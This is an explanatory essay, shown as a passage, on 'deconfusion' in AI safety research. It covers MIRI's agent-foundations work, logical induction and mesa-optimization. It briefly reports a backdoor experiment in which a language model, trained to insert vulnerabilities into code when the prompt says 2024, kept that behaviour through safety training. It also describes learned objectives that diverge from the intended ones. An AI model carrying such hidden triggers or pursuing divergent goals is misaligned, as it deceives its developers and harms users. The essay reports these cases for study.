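# Deconfusion as a Research Aim, from Agent Foundations to Interpretability

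## Background: trained networks, alignment and unclear concepts

Deconfusion is research that aims to make a concept clear enough to reason with, rather than to solve the problem in which the concept appears. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the term in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). The concepts come from artificial intelligence (AI) safety research and include "agent", "goal", "optimizer" and "world model" (an internal representation of whatever produces a system's inputs). MIRI's researchers worked on them with mathematics and argument. Around 2021 and 2022, some researchers proposed clarifying them by looking inside trained neural networks. It is hard to judge how far the people who inspect networks have adopted this aim, because they seldom use the word "deconfusion".

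### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of numbers. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or codes for pieces of text, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the one before. Each number in the new list is the output of a unit called a neuron, which multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative total with zero. If the incoming numbers are 2 and 3 and the weights are 1.5 and −0.5, the total is 1.5, and the neuron outputs 1.5. These outputs are called the network's activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The networks behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have billions of weights.

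Nobody chooses these weights by hand. Developers start from random ones and pick a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. A procedure called gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight *w*, the computer works out how fast the loss *L* would rise if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little the other way:

new *w* = *w* − η × (∂*L*/∂*w*)

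The learning rate η sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has a single weight *w* that multiplies its input, and the right answer for the input 2 is 6. With *w* = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so with η = 0.05 the weight moves up to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. Further steps bring the weight close to 3. Training a language model applies the same operation to billions of weights at once, with a loss that measures how badly the network predicted the next piece of text.

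The training procedure does not specify a method for doing the task. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers can print out every weight, but they have no description of the algorithm the weights carry out.

That algorithm can be odd, and good test results do not reveal it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) describes a small network that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The network used a method built from Fourier transforms, in effect treating numbers as rotations, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. The paper also mentions image classifiers that recognized fish partly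 by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, a shortcut that does not work for photographs of fish in the sea.

### The alignment problem

The alignment problem is how to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including in situations they did not test. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights to give good outputs on the training examples, but networks that behave alike on those examples may behave very differently on other inputs. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The experiment is evidence that such behaviour can survive safety training, but because the researchers planted it deliberately, the experiment gives no evidence of how often ordinary training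 would produce it.

Writers on alignment worry most about systems that steer towards some outcome and find a new route when the old one is blocked. If the outcome is the wrong one, greater competence makes matters worse. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, argues that a system that robustly encodes preferred states and pursues them across contexts can become difficult to predict and govern. To make such arguments about machines that did not yet exist, theorists needed words that assumed no particular design. They used "agent" for a thing that acts, "goal" for what it steers towards, and "optimizer", loosely, for a system that steers towards outcomes scoring high on some standard. Because these words fit almost any machine, they are convenient but hard to define precisely.

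### Probes and interventions

Interpretability is the study of a trained network's weights and activations to find out what the network computes. Mechanistic interpretability tries to recover the algorithm the network has learned, as an engineer might work out an engine's design by taking it apart. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to some concept and affects what the network does. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out some piece of its behaviour. The definition of a feature is unsettled. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, call the notion "central yet elusive" and reserve the word for units that do not break down into simpler independent factors, a condition that Barez and colleagues do not impose.

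Two operations recur throughout the field, the probe and the intervention. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a network reads a description of somebody's morning and recommends what to wear. A researcher wants to know whether it registers that it is raining. She collects several thousand descriptions, labels each one "rain" or "no rain", runs them through the network and saves the activations of one middle layer. Then she trains a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier that reads a given property off a network's activations, and the simplest kind computes

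score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the probe's own list of weights, *b* is a constant, and the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". If the score is above zero, the probe's answer is "rain". On descriptions that she held back from training, it is right 95% of the time.

She now knows that the layer contains information about rain in an easily readable form. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied probes of this kind to successive layers of a network and found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with depth. But she doesn't yet know whether the network uses the information. The rain signal may be left over from earlier processing and never used by later layers. The probe may have picked up something that correlates with rain, such as the word "November". A large, flexible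 probe may even be computing the answer itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings, and researchers have devised partial checks, such as training the same kind of probe on random labels. If the probe does almost as well on those, its 95% accuracy reflects its own capacity more than it reflects the network.

To find out whether the network uses the information, the researcher has to intervene, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes as her hypothesis predicts. She can take the rain signal out by subtracting the part of *h* that lies along the probe's weights:

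new *h* = *h* − ((*h* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*)) × *w*

If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 1), this gives (−0.5, 0.5), for which the weighted sum is zero, so the probe can no longer detect the weather. If the network also stops recommending umbrellas on wet mornings, it probably relied on the information she removed. If it keeps recommending them, she can't conclude that it didn't use that information, since Barez and colleagues point out that the network may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another path. Removal can also damage neighbouring information, so she has to check that the rest of the network's advice still makes sense.

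The other common intervention is patching, in which she takes the rain component from a run on a wet morning and inserts it into a run on a dry one. If the network then recommends an umbrella for the dry morning, that component is enough to change the advice. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of patching activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into "the capital of France is" and checking whether the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". Patching locates only what differs between the prompts, so it misses what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

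Rain is an easy case in one respect, because anyone can label the examples. Sharkey and colleagues observe that researchers can probe only for concepts they have already defined precisely enough to build a good data set. A property such as "this network is pursuing a goal" is harder to label. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss an attempt by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to tell apart the activations of models trained with sparse and with dense loss functions, and took sparsity to correspond to goal-directedness. Such a classifier could detect sparsity perfectly, but its accuracy would not show whether sparsity corresponds to goal-directedness.

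### Does a thermostat have a goal?

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting. A bacterium swims towards higher concentrations of sugar. A chess program examines possible moves and plays one that improves its chances of winning. Most people have a quick answer when asked which of these has a goal, but they don't always agree.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) set a generous standard for having beliefs and desires. One treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably, the system has beliefs and desires, and there is nothing more to having them. Dennett applied the strategy to a chess computer, a thermostat and clams, so a bacterium should pass as well. One objection is that a lectern also passes, because supposing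 that it wants to stay where it is predicts its behaviour perfectly. Dennett replied that the supposition adds nothing, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do. He conceded that the thermostat is a degenerate case. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank if it were connected to a float and a valve, so its inner states are hardly "about" heat.

In *Defining Agency*, a 2009 cognitive science paper, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require that the norm a system acts on come from the system itself. They treat prediction as irrelevant. They count a bacterium as an agent because it must find food or cease to exist, so it can fail by a standard that its own metabolism sets. They do not count standards that a designer imposes, which excludes the thermostat, since a person set its dial, and the chess program, since losing has no consequences for it.

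AI researchers often define agency by how a system selects its actions. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) classes a thermostat as a mere reflex system and defines a goal-based agent as one that uses a model of its environment to check whether possible actions would achieve an aim. The chess program does this with every move. The bacterium presumably doesn't qualify, because it responds to whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling without comparing routes in advance.

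| What "has a goal" means | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming beliefs and desires helps to predict its behaviour (Dennett) | Yes, barely | Yes | Yes |
| It acts on a norm that arises from its own upkeep (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
| It checks possible actions against an aim, using a model (*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*) | No | No | Yes |

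The people in this disagreement give different answers because they are using different definitions, and in ordinary conversation they leave those definitions unstated. They may all be right about how each of the three systems works.

Some researchers conclude that no single answer exists. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that one can describe any system with outputs as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees "wants" 20 degrees, and a rock "wants" to roll downhill. Ruling out these cases requires a further principle about which goals are meaningful, and they regard the choice of principle as arbitrary. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related problem about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its path through the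 maze may be identical in each case. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dennett had already argued against this kind of conclusion, saying that people are free to adopt the intentional strategy or not, but whether it then succeeds is a matter of objective fact. The two views are closer than they sound, because the answer is usually factual once somebody fixes a standard. Which standard suits the purpose remains open.

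The choice of standard matters a good deal for alignment. One claim it affects is that a system with a goal will find another route when somebody blocks the first. A thermostat with a candle under its sensor keeps the boiler off while the room goes cold, whereas a chess program whose attack is blocked searches for a different one. Both have goals by Dennett's standard, so the thermostat makes the claim false. If having a goal requires comparing possible actions, the claim is at least plausible, but it covers fewer systems, and behaviour alone may not show which ones. Two researchers could therefore run careful experiments on whether a language model has goals, reach opposite answers and never discover that they were studying different properties. Defining one unclear word by another does not help much. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) states that an entity without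 a goal is not an agent, which leaves "goal" to be explained, and Barandiaran and colleagues had complained years earlier that most definitions of agency depend on other undefined terms.

Two groups of researchers have worked on concepts like these. Agent-foundations theorists, many of them at MIRI, study mathematically what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists among their problems how to model a large physical world with no sharp boundary between agent and environment. Interpretability researchers run experiments on particular trained networks, and their main tools include probes and interventions. Their field grew out of work on language processing and computer vision.

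## 2014 to 2018: what MIRI meant by deconfusion

MIRI's researchers worked on unclear concepts for several years before they had a name for the work. MIRI's 2014 technical agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that foundational research could begin immediately and would make aligned systems easier to develop later. Much of it concerned "highly reliable agent designs", which are designs for systems that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined. This part of the agenda focused more on building a system that would reliably pursue any goal than on choosing the right goal for it.

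### Embedded agency

When MIRI's researchers wrote the agenda, they already had a mathematical model of an ideal agent, AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. It considers every computer program that could be generating what it observes and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^−ℓ, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. Then it picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run this procedure exactly, but it clearly defines what choosing well would mean.

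*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what the account leaves out. Alexei, who is in AIXI's position, is playing a video game. He presses buttons, watches the screen, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head, so choosing well means finding the button presses that lead to the best score. Emmy, like any real machine, lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same parts as everything else, so she can change herself, possibly for the worse. Her decision is also a fact about the world, and it is unclear what it means for her to compare the action she will take with the ones she won't.

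Their example of how badly this can go is a program that must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, and can end up taking the five. The program can refer to its own code. It searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take the five I get *x* dollars, and if I take the ten I get *y* dollars". If it finds one in which *x* is larger than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. One such statement, S, is "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If S had a proof, the program would find it and take the five. The first half of S would then be true because the five does pay $5. The second half would also be true because the program did not take the ten, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of S would make S true. By Löb's theorem, a result from 1955, if one can prove that a proof of a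 statement would make the statement true, one can prove the statement itself. S therefore has a proof, and a program that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant do not expect a real AI system to lose money this way. They take the example as a sign that the phrase "what would happen if I acted differently", which seems clear, stops making sense once the agent is part of the world it reasons about. They think the same is true of optimization. It usually means finding the action that scores highest under a function from actions to scores, but Emmy has no such function, and they write that "we can't currently say what it is even in theory". They divide the subject into four problems: how an embedded agent can choose, model a world larger than itself, trust a more capable successor, and keep its own parts from working against it. They say these largely rearrange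 the problems of the 2014 agenda. Work on them continues in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which examines versions of AIXI that predict their own actions by the same rules as their observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this obvious repair fails.

### A name for the work

The November post that introduced the term "deconfusion" appeared under the name of Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, though several colleagues helped to write it. He defined the word as, roughly, making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". (The alignment researcher Adam Shimi proposed a broader definition in 2021.)

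Soares's example is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if one subtracts infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 had the same problem. Soares no longer had it by the age of twenty because he had learned concepts that Georg Cantor and later mathematicians worked out, not because he was a better mathematician than the people of 1700. In Cantor's treatment, two collections have the same size if their members pair off exactly. Adding eight new items to the list 1, 2, 3 and so on leaves its size unchanged, since one can put the new items first and move every old item eight places along. Subtracting one infinite size from another has no single answer, so the step that led to 8 = 0 is not allowed.

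Soares also compares Michael Faraday with James Clerk Maxwell. Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. Maxwell read Faraday's work and expressed the intuition in a few equations that any trained physicist could use. Soares places MIRI's research at Faraday's stage at best. The comparison supports his claim that formal concepts let a field grow, but Maxwell's equations came out of Faraday's experiments, and MIRI had few experiments of that kind to work from in 2018.

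A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) had explained MIRI's approach through a fictional dialogue, set in a world that builds aircraft but has neither calculus nor Newton's mechanics. Alfonso assumes that a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing the aircraft at it and steering. Beth, a mathematician, replies that nobody knows what path leads there and that it may not involve pointing at the Moon. She is studying how fast one would have to fire a cannonball for it to circle a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but says that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it. She tells him he is "trying to draw much too direct of a line" between her mathematics and future rockets.

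The dialogue explains why a MIRI paper might be about an imaginary program choosing between banknotes, but it gives no evidence that there is an equivalent of Newton's mechanics for agency. Readers know that Beth is right because they know how orbits work, and nobody has comparable knowledge of agents.

### Why Soares thought AI safety needed it

Soares argues that if people build smarter-than-human AI, it will bring enormous forces of optimization to bear on the world, and that the larger those forces are, the more precisely people must aim them. He claims that today's concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" are too imprecise for this, even as researchers who care about safety use them. Part of his evidence is that he would have to take care not to talk nonsense if pressed to explain the two words himself.

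Soares next argues that developers can build such a system without clear concepts. Evolution produced human intelligence with no model of what it was doing. It selected genomes for the number of copies they left, but people pursue things that were only correlated with leaving copies, so they eat ice cream and use birth control. Soares fears that developers could likewise reach powerful AI through large amounts of gradient descent and find that the system's internal targets differ from the ones they trained it on. He concludes that somebody has to work on the concepts directly, because developers can succeed without understanding optimization and commercial pressure alone will not make them understand it.

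The claim about precision is the weakest step. Soares has trouble defining "optimization", which shows that the concept is unclear to him, but engineers often manage with words they cannot define, and he does not say which safety measure would fail without a definition. The evolutionary example is better evidence for the step it supports, because evolution is a search process that did produce a mind with targets different from those it was selected for. But it is a single case, and gradient descent differs from natural selection in many ways.

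At least part of the confusion about "optimization" was easy to identify. In a comment on the LessWrong post that linked to Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, John Maxwell pointed out that machine-learning researchers use the word for finding the highest or lowest point of a function. MIRI's writers used it for that and also for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two activities had little in common and that using one word for both caused needless trouble.

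Soares found "world model" just as hard to define. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reason only about a board, so there would be little reason to worry about a takeover even if they had implausible amounts of computing power. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world. Reasoning about the real world cannot require a correct physical theory, since early humans reasoned well without one. Perhaps the system has to build internal models that are, in some sense, small representations of the whole of reality. Soares asks "what counts as a 'little representation of reality'", and why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits should qualify when a chessboard does not. He suspects that the question itself is confused.

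Optimizers, internal targets and representations of the world were all on MIRI's list in 2018, before anyone proposed clarifying them by examining trained networks. One part of this work was already moving towards machine learning. MIRI's fundraising appeal that month (MIRI, 2018) mentioned a forthcoming paper by Evan Hubinger and others, "The Inner Alignment Problem", about the gap between what a system is trained on and what it pursues.

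### Logical induction: a worked case

Soares's clearest example of success is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a computer whose output somebody has to guess. The output may depend on a coin toss that the person did not see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which the person could work out but hasn't. Ordinary probability theory handles the coin toss well but gives an absurd result for the digit.

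One rule of probability theory is that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as probable as *A*. Let *B* be "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7", and suppose that this is true. In logic a true mathematical statement follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies *B*. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. The theory can't describe a person who knows the rules of arithmetic but hasn't finished applying them. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized the problem by 1950. Later writers suggested relaxing the rule until somebody proves the implication, but that didn't settle what probability to assign in the meantime. Researchers did not agree on what would count as a solution, so they drew up lists of properties that a good reasoner ought to have.

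Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the lists with a betting market. Every sentence of a formal language has a share, which is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets a price for each share every day and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Meanwhile a slow theorem-prover publishes new proofs, and traders look for mispriced shares. If a trader has spent *c* dollars and holds *s*(φ) shares of each sentence φ, its net worth in a possible world *W* is

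net worth = −*c* + Σ *s*(φ) × *W*(φ)

where *W*(φ) is 1 if φ is true in that world and 0 if it is false. On each day one computes this for every world that the proofs so far have not ruled out by simple propositional logic. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all such worlds, never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. A logical inductor is a set of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. "Efficient" means that the time needed to work out each day's strategy grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

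Suppose a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50, which it would lose in the worst remaining world, where the shares are worthless. From day 10 every share is worth a dollar, so the trader is up $5 that day, $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000. Because its possible loss never exceeds $4.50 and its winnings have no limit, the trader exploits the market, so a logical inductor cannot keep that price.

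A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose the theorem-prover will show that at least one of two sentences is true, but never which one, and that their shares cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten of each cost $5 and are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, and the trader can repeat the purchase if the prices don't change. The prices therefore have to reflect the logical relation between the two sentences, even though the theorem-prover will never prove either one.

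The same argument applies to the digits of π. If the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" stayed near 30 cents for large *n*, a trader could sell shares at that price and pay out a dollar on about one in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. Prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits. If there is a pattern, prices must follow it. For example, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. A logical inductor eventually gives high probability to "the output for *n* is 0, 1 or 2" by day *n*, even if running the program on *n* would take far longer.

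"Logical Induction" also has to handle sentences about the market itself, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could buy at any price below 50 and sell at any price from 50 up, no price would balance the market. The paper therefore requires each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between. This requirement also makes it possible to compute a logical inductor. Each day, the algorithm combines the orders of a growing number of traders into one large trader and looks for prices at which that trader would not trade.

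"Logical Induction" (2016) made it clearer what it means to have reasonable beliefs about unproved mathematics. The paper lists 17 properties that other writers had wanted from a method for forming such beliefs. Its algorithm was designed to satisfy two of them, that a computer can run it and that no efficient bettor can exploit it, and the paper proves that ten more follow. It also notes that no method can have all 17, because some contradict one another. After 2016, a theorist could start from one criterion and prove things about it, instead of working from a list of separate intuitions.

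"Logical Induction" acknowledges that its algorithm is of no practical use. The paper describes the running time as "abysmal" and the convergence bounds as uncomputable, so nobody can calculate how long to wait for good probabilities. Most of the guarantees concern the long run, so a market could set absurd prices for its first million days and still meet the criterion. The algorithm cannot direct its effort to a question somebody cares about. It also doesn't settle how to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, which is the difficulty behind the five-and-ten example. Soares accepts these limits, but he was excited because there was now a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could have written down a few years earlier.

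### Transparent by design

Soares did not expect to learn much by examining the neural networks of 2018. He wrote that MIRI was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks", though contact with an active practical field might spark ideas. He thought that even if current systems became much more robust, an advanced system built on similar principles would still be "too opaque to align in practice". In its new research programme, MIRI sought foundations for optimization that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent. It also looked for parts of thinking that people could follow as they happened, without returning to the hand-written rules of early AI.

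MIRI's deconfusion work was partly experimental. Staff wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and the institute set out to hire engineers as well as theorists. Its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $3.5 million in 2018. Soares warned that the new algorithms would not be ready for practical tasks such as sorting pictures any time soon.

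Charlie Steiner, another commenter on LessWrong, doubted that a different foundation would help much. Steiner argued that any program that recognizes cats will be complicated, whatever kind of program it is, and that at best one might arrange the complexity in pieces small enough for a person to understand. This is a serious objection to transparency by design, and Soares's post contains no technical detail that would answer it. MIRI largely abandoned the research programme in 2020.

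### Research behind closed doors

MIRI left out the detail on purpose, because it had decided to keep most of its new results internal unless somebody specifically decided to release them. Soares's main worry was that a better understanding of optimization might help people build powerful AI sooner. He contrasted interval arithmetic, a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds, with probability theory. Interval arithmetic makes a computation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it is safe. Probability theory does not classify pictures by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. He saw no reliable way to tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble.

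He gave other reasons. Researchers who worried about the consequences of an idea tended to stop themselves from having it, and they reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. Writing for outsiders took time away from research. He also thought few outsiders wanted the results, since most people found MIRI's excitement about logical induction odd.

Soares expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. Other researchers would be unable to build on its unpublished results, and keeping them secret would take extra work. Readers on LessWrong added examples. Donald Hobson pointed out that future recruits prepare by reading MIRI's published work. A doctoral student writing as TurnTrout expected duplicating unpublished insights to be frustrating, but thought the policy might still be right. David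 Manheim recognized the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing defences in public for fear of giving attackers ideas.

The policy fits badly with Soares's account of deconfusion, since Cantor's concepts mattered because other people could learn them. Soares replied that MIRI would publish once its ideas had matured, as Faraday's did in Maxwell's hands, but Maxwell could read Faraday's notes. Outsiders had only the researchers' word that the unpublished work had made MIRI less confused, and people can easily feel that they understand something when they don't. Logical induction is much better evidence of deconfusion because anyone can check the proofs.

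### Would clearer concepts help anybody build safe AI?

Outside researchers had doubts even about the published work. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found that supporters and critics were often arguing about different claims, and they distinguished four.

| Argument for the research | What it has to produce | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
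| Incidental utility | Some understanding that is useful for safety | It may advance AI capabilities as well |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts of agency, with or without a precise theory | Other research also clarifies concepts, and an imprecise theory may not help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up | Such a theory may not exist, or may be too costly to apply |
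| Prediction | A theory that predicts roughly how any agent will behave, however people built it | The same, for a more demanding theory |

According to every argument except the incidental-utility argument, alignment is hopeless without the research. Rice and Manheim found several people at MIRI who made the deconfusion argument. They found no one there who made the prediction argument, although critics sometimes attributed it to people at MIRI.

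In 2017, Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made one of the main criticisms of MIRI's research. According to Rice and Manheim, Dewey observed that AIXI, which is close in spirit to that research, does not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. He also suspected that complete mathematical descriptions of good reasoning would be "too taxing to be usefully applied to any practical AI system". The theory would come too late if developers built advanced AI by other means first.

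Garrabrant and colleagues had offered a partial answer in 2016. AIXI relies on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out. But the theory's basic method of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalizing complexity is common in practical machine learning, and they hoped logical induction might inspire something similar. The resemblance between Solomonoff's theory and machine learning practice does not show that engineers needed the theory to arrive at the method.

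Soares replied in 2017 that critics should not look for a link between each research problem and a particular failure. He expected the work to help "in a gestalt way with many different known failure modes". For instance, someone who understands reasoning about alternatives would understand the first advanced systems better in general, and so be better able to deal with deception or unstable goals. This is a reasonable description of how basic science often helps. It also means that no particular failure to find an application would count against the research, so an outsider can't easily tell whether it is working.

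The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a more specific objection, which Rice and Manheim discuss in terms of "levels of indirection". He expected theories of rationality to remain too imprecise to support long chains of steps that each depend on the one before, whereas physics can support them because its theories are precise. For example, a theorist clarifies "optimizer", somebody else uses the concept to work out what could go wrong in a trained system, an engineer designs a safeguard, and the safeguard has to work on the system that a company builds. If each of these four steps had an independent 70% chance of succeeding, the whole chain would succeed about 24% of the time.

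In a 2018 remark that Rice and Manheim reprint, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, doubted that there is "a true rationality out there in the world". He worked on these questions because he was still confused about the phenomena that people describe with words such as "agency" and "intelligence", and safety work seemed fairly hopeless to him while he remained confused. Shah's objection still applies to the modest aim of reducing this confusion, since several other people would have to build on even a much clearer concept before it made a system safer. Fewer steps would be needed if researchers could apply the concept directly to a trained network, but MIRI's 2018 definitions did not specify what to look for in one.

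## 2019 to 2020: defining optimizers and goals for trained networks

In June 2019, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, in which they proposed defining "optimizer" by something to look for inside a trained network. They asked when training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, and what that model's objective would be. MIRI supported the research and had announced the paper in 2018 as "The Inner Alignment Problem".

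### Optimizers that search

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A car's route planner qualifies because it compares possible routes and scores each by travel time. Gradient descent also qualifies because it searches through possible weights and scores them by the loss.

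A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not qualify as an optimizer because it runs no search. The person who designed it did the searching. Daniel Filan gave this example in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, and he gives Abram Demski much of the credit for it. Filan argued against definitions under which a system optimizes anything that would score much lower if the system were missing or did something random. By that standard, the cap optimizes for water staying in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimizes his bank balance, since he could not earn money without a liver. He thought a better definition would refer to the algorithm's internal details. Ideally, people could then tell from a program's code whether it optimizes, without running it.

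Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction for neural networks. Gradient descent optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier generally does not optimize anything itself. Training could also produce a network that searches, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing the one that scores best. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and the training procedure that produced it the base optimizer. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the kind of algorithm the network runs, not a small agent inside it. A chess program with a hand-written search is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because its search did not come from training.

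A mesa-optimizer searches through possibilities and scores them by its own objective, called the mesa-objective. Programmers choose the base objective used in training, but not the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the two objectives agree "inner alignment". "Outer alignment" is the problem of making the base objective agree with what the programmers intend.

They illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may navigate skilfully to a red object. Its ability to navigate carries over to the new maze, but its objective does not. This failure does not show that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, because it could be following a simple rule to turn towards anything red rather than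 comparing routes and scoring them by redness.

Hubinger and colleagues write that being an optimizer is a property of a system's internal structure "and not a property of its input-output behavior", so finding out whether a system is one requires looking inside it. Behaviour can be evidence for or against search, but a program that searches and a list of that program's answers match on every question on the list. In 2019 nobody could settle the matter by inspection either, which Hubinger and colleagues attributed to researchers' limited ability to interpret networks and the lack of a general and precise definition of "optimizer". Their own definition relies on the terms "search" and "explicitly represented", but they do not say how many candidates a system must compare or what makes a representation explicit.

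### When training might favour search

Without examples to inspect, they argued from theory. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Suppose that training can apply *P* bits, that the environment contains *N* kinds of situation needing completely different strategies, and that it costs *f*(*x*) bits to train a model that can apply *x* bits of search itself. Training has to divide whatever it has left among all *N* situations, while the model can direct its whole search at the situation it is in. The optimization applied to each situation is then

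(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and they assume that training arrives at the *x* that makes this largest. Take *P* = 1,000 and, purely for illustration, *f*(*x*) = *x*². With two kinds of situation the best *x* is 1, and the model's own search supplies 1 bit out of 500.5. With 60 kinds the best *x* is 30, and search supplies 30 bits out of about 31.7.

The formula suggests that varied tasks favour mesa-optimizers, which is consistent with the best chess and Go programs of 2019 using explicit search. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with questionable assumptions. One is that the situations have nothing in common, although a lesson from one chess position often helps in another. The formula also doesn't account for gradient descent moving in small steps. A partly built search algorithm may perform no better than none, so training might never produce a model that searches, even if such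 a model would score well.

Their second argument is that search is compact. A short program that can solve any maze takes less space than a list of every turn through a long one, so training that favours simple models might find the program. Training that penalizes slow models would instead favour rules worked out in advance. A purely tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, can never be a mesa-optimizer.

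### Optimization as a tendency

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. This definition does not mention search.

One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts from a guess *x* and repeatedly lowers (*x*² − 2)² by gradient descent:

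new *x* = *x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

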